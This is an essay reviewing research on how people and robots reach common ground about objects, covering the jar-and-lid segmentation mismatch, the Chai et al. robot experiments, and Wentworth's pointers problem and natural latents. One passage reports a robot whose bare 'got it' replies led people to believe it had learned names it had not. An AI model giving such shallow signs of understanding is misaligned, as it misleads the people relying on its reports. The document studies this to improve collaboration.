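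Three pairs of people held 24 conversations about 177 named items. The vision program had represented only 9 of these correctly. It had misrecognised 150, and the other 18 were missing or merged with a neighbour. These 18 are most like the case of the jar and lid.

Liu and colleagues then wrote a program to do the matcher's job. It turns the director's descriptions into one graph and the vision program's output into another, then looks for the cheapest way to match them up. The cost of matching a described thing $a$ to a seen thing $a'$ is

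$$C(a, a') = \sum_k -\ln f_k(v_k, v'_k),$$

where $f_k$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the word $v_k$ fits the visual measurement $v'_k$ for property $k$, such as colour or type. Relations between things add further costs.

Suppose the director mentions a blue can behind the car. The program perceives that can as an unknown blue object, with a fit of 0.8 for colour and 0.1 for type, which gives a mismatch score of about 2.5 (lower is better). A purple can elsewhere has fits of 0.2 and 0.9 and a score of 1.7, so the program would choose the wrong object if it used only colour and type. If the fit for "behind the car" is 0.9 for the unknown object and 0.05 for the purple can, the scores become 2.6 and 4.7, and the program correctly chooses the unknown object.

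The program handled 39% of the misrecognised items correctly using properties alone, and 66% when it also used relations. For the 18 missing or merged items, success meant detecting that the description matched nothing in the program's view. It did this 8 times with relations and 6 times without, but these numbers are too small to show that relations helped here. Even then, the program could detect only that it had no unit for an item, not that the item was half of something it did have. It also worked from descriptions that people had annotated by hand, which made its task easier.

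*Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, She and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with a real robot. Each of 24 people talked to a small humanoid robot about four arrangements of ten everyday objects, and tried to teach it the secret names of six of the objects. The researchers controlled how many objects the robot failed to recognise. In half of the conversations, the robot only accepted or rejected what the person told it and pointed at the object it had picked out. In the other half, it also described what it saw there, such as by saying that it couldn't see a can but did see something blue.

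A conversation ended when the person believed the robot had learned all six names, or when the robot had gone three minutes without learning anything. The right-hand column gives the average number of names the robot had actually learned in the conversations that people believed were complete.

| Objects not recognised | Robot's replies | People believed it complete | Correct names out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
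| 10% or 30% | Accept or reject | 17 of 24 | 3.5 |
| 10% or 30% | Also describe | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |
| 60% or 90% | Accept or reject | 14 of 24 | 2.4 |
| 60% or 90% | Also describe | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |

When the robot recognised little and said little, most people were satisfied even though it had fewer than half of the names right. Chai and colleagues conclude that a bare "got it" leads people to think the robot has understood when it hasn't, and that descriptions reveal the errors.

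I would be a little more cautious about the third column than they are.

The robot's descriptions also gave its language program more to keep track of. When the robot recognised little, the program correctly identified what a phrase referred to 74% of the time without the descriptions and 61% with them. Some conversations may therefore have stalled because the robot lost track of what was being referred to, rather than because the person had noticed an error.

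The researchers repeated the 53 unfinished conversations, this time with a person correcting the language program. When the robot recognised few objects, it averaged 4.5 correct names with descriptions and 3.3 without. When it recognised most of them, descriptions made little difference. These averages again cover only the conversations that people believed were complete, but they fit the conclusion that descriptions help most when the two parties see the table most differently.

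Vision models have since become far better at recognising cups and cans, but the habit of accepting references too readily has lasted longer. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests for several known faults in AI systems, including leaving the person to do most of the work of reaching an understanding and giving only shallow signs of having understood.

Chai and colleagues' robot failed to recognise objects, but it did not mistake separate objects for one. Describing what it sees might help less when a robot treats the jar and its lid as a single object. If that robot says "I see a jar", most people will assume it knows the lid is separate. To expose the mismatch, the robot would have to say what it expects to move together, such as "I'll put this whole thing in the drawer".

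### Asking, announcing and demonstrating

A robot that is unsure how to interpret a request can ask the person what they meant. Let $p$ be the chance that its interpretation is wrong, $c$ the loss from acting on a wrong interpretation, and $q$ the loss from asking a question. Asking is worthwhile if $pc > q$. If a wrongly stored jar takes a minute to move to the right place and a question takes five seconds, the robot should ask whenever $p$ is above 5/60, or about 8%.

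The rule depends on the robot's estimate of $p$, which a mismatch can distort. A robot that treats "lid" as another word for "jar" detects no ambiguity and won't ask. Announcing the plan works even then, because the person can spot a mistake the robot has missed.

A demonstration can show a robot an object it had not recognised as separate, and name that object too. If a person unscrews the lid and says "this", the robot sees a new boundary and hears a word for the lid. The robot can also use a demonstration to check its understanding. Before carrying anything away, it could grip what it believes to be the lid and raise it by a centimetre. If the glass comes up as well, the person knows what has gone wrong. This test works like the pushes robots use to find objects, except that a person interprets the result.

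### Wanting things to be true of objects

When an AI system misunderstands a request, people usually notice quickly, for example because an object ends up in the wrong drawer. But people also have lasting wishes about objects, such as wanting a tree to survive or a family teapot to stay intact, and an AI system might act on these wishes for years without anyone checking each step.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why such wishes are hard to hand over. He models a person as an agent that chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value,

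$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\Lambda) \mid do(a)\big],$$

where $u$ measures how much the person values an outcome and $\Lambda$ stands for latent variables, the things in the person's model of the world that the person infers and doesn't directly observe. Trees, rocks and cars are all latent in this sense, since the eyes receive only light. The person wants the real tree to live, and a convincing picture of a living tree won't do. But the person isn't thinking of the positions of the tree's atoms either. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another agent's model of it, corresponds to the person's variables.

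Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to an object in a person's model, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. In more ordinary cases, an AI system that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, but the system's own model may not include the things the person cares about. For example, a kitchen robot's owner may want the jam to keep, which requires the lid to be on the jar. If the robot's model doesn't allow the lid to be anywhere else, the robot can't compare "on" with "off".

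A capable language model would be able to explain what "lid" means and why people put lids on jam jars. This helps, but a system can interpret a wish correctly without acting on it. Developers still have to train the system to pursue what the words refer to, and not merely whatever gets approval.

### When one agent's units translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when translation is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

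$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The condition on the left, mediation, means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything that connects the two observations. The condition on the right, redundancy, means that either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$. For example, two small patches in a picture of a bicycle may each reveal the bicycle's colour.

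If Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is natural, Bob can compute it from any variable of his own that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must contain all the information that the two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, share, and this includes $\Lambda$ because each observation determines it. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine $\Lambda$, because Bob could use either one as his explanation. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the translation.

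In their 2024 post, Wentworth and Lorell sketch how natural latents might apply to a teacup. The cup's shape stays the same as the cup moves, so it can be determined from observations at any one time. After enough random movement, the cup's earlier state gives no information about its current state except its shape. The shape is therefore a candidate for a natural latent across time. The cup's path is a candidate for a natural latent across its particles, because the path of any one particle, together with the shape, determines the paths of all the others.

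The kitchen robot can work out the path of the glass from the path of a particle in the lid, but the person can't, because the person knows that lids come off. They therefore predict different results from twisting the lid, whereas the theorem assumes that their predictions agree. Its guarantee covers the closed jar, about which they do agree, but not the boundary between the lid and the glass, which only the person knows about. Once the robot has watched a lid come off, their predictions can agree again.

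The theorem also assumes that both agents split what they observe into the same pieces. Wentworth is willing to assume that different agents will agree on which things are near each other in space and time. This is reasonable for two agents with cameras and doesn't presuppose objects. The 2024 post acknowledges a harder problem, which is that its definition of shape combines all the rigid bodies in a scene into a single variable, so it would describe a table of cups without separating one cup from the next.

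Their numerical check compared the categories produced by two runs of the same clustering program, started from different points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The labels largely agreed, but both runs received the same four measurements of each flower, so the check can't show what happens between agents that divide a scene differently. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) asks whether a person and a robot looking at a tree would be talking about the same thing, and proposes examples for trying out the mathematics. The examples include balls, oranges and dogs, but the author adds, "We haven't even started to talk about parts and composition".

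### Systems that can separate more than people can

An AI system might one day divide the world into finer units than people do. It could then represent everything people refer to by joining units, but it would still have to find the right combination. Suppose a restoration robot can separately remove ten layers and fragments of an old teapot, including the glaze, the tea stains and an earlier repair. There are $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ ways to combine them, and the owner would mean at most a few of these by "teapot". Which ones would depend on the owner, since some would want the stains removed and others would be upset to lose them.

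If the robot replaces one fragment a week with an exact copy, the owner may not be able to say whether it is still the family teapot after a year, because they have never needed to decide. Wentworth makes a similar point about actions that don't fit into a person's model of the world at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. A demonstration can't recover a boundary that the person hasn't drawn, so the robot would have to ask before it acted, and accept that the owner may only then be deciding.

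A software agent that manages files can also count objects differently from a person, because the count can depend on the action. On many computers, one file can have two names. Editing the contents in place under one name changes them under the other, but deleting one name leaves the other intact. The two names therefore refer to one unit for editing and two for deleting. Copying causes more trouble because it produces a second file, whereas moving a jar never produces a second jar. A person who says "delete the report" may mean the document on the screen, every copy of it, or every copy plus the paragraphs that a colleague has pasted into an email.

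On a computer, neither the agent's way of dividing things into objects nor the person's has to be finer than the other. The agent can change a single character of hidden data that the person doesn't know exists, while the person may regard two halves of one file as separate pieces of work. Nearness in space, which Wentworth relies on, gives little guidance about which files belong together. Misunderstandings are easier to correct than in a kitchen, because the agent can list the files it is about to delete, or make the change on a copy, and let the person look before anything is lost.

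### Human units without human hands

A robot in 2026 can start out knowing more than the one with the jar. Video models learn from footage of people moving objects, and language models learn from text in which people do things like unscrew lids and put them back. A robot using such models could learn which things people treat as separate objects, even if it can't manipulate them as people do. Similarly, a person who has never operated a crane knows that a container can be lifted off a ship. Wentworth and Lorell add that different neural networks tend to develop similar internal representations, many of which people can interpret, and they see this as evidence that shared concepts are the normal outcome.

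This is a strong reply for household objects but weaker evidence about agents with different abilities. Many of the networks learned from pictures people took and text people wrote, so their agreement may come from the shared data rather than from the world. Human data also leave gaps in how networks identify parts of objects. For example, SAM 3 outlined a robot's whole arm instead of its gripper.

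A system may know what a word means without using that knowledge when it acts. For example, a robot's language model could correctly describe how to unscrew a lid while its controller, trained only on closed jars, plans every movement as if the jar and lid were one object. Further training on the robot's own actions might connect the language model's knowledge to the controller's planning, or it might gradually lead the robot to divide things into different objects than people do, in ways that suit its tools better.

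The experiments with Steels's robots and at Michigan State varied what the partners could see or how well they recognised it, but not what they could physically separate. *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2016) does list action among the abilities in which people and robots differ. To test directly the effect of a difference in what partners can separate, researchers could take a model trained on human video and text, give it tools that split things people leave whole, and train it further on the results. They could then ask it to bring ordinary objects and their parts, and count how often it brought the wrong thing and how often someone noticed the misunderstanding before it did so.
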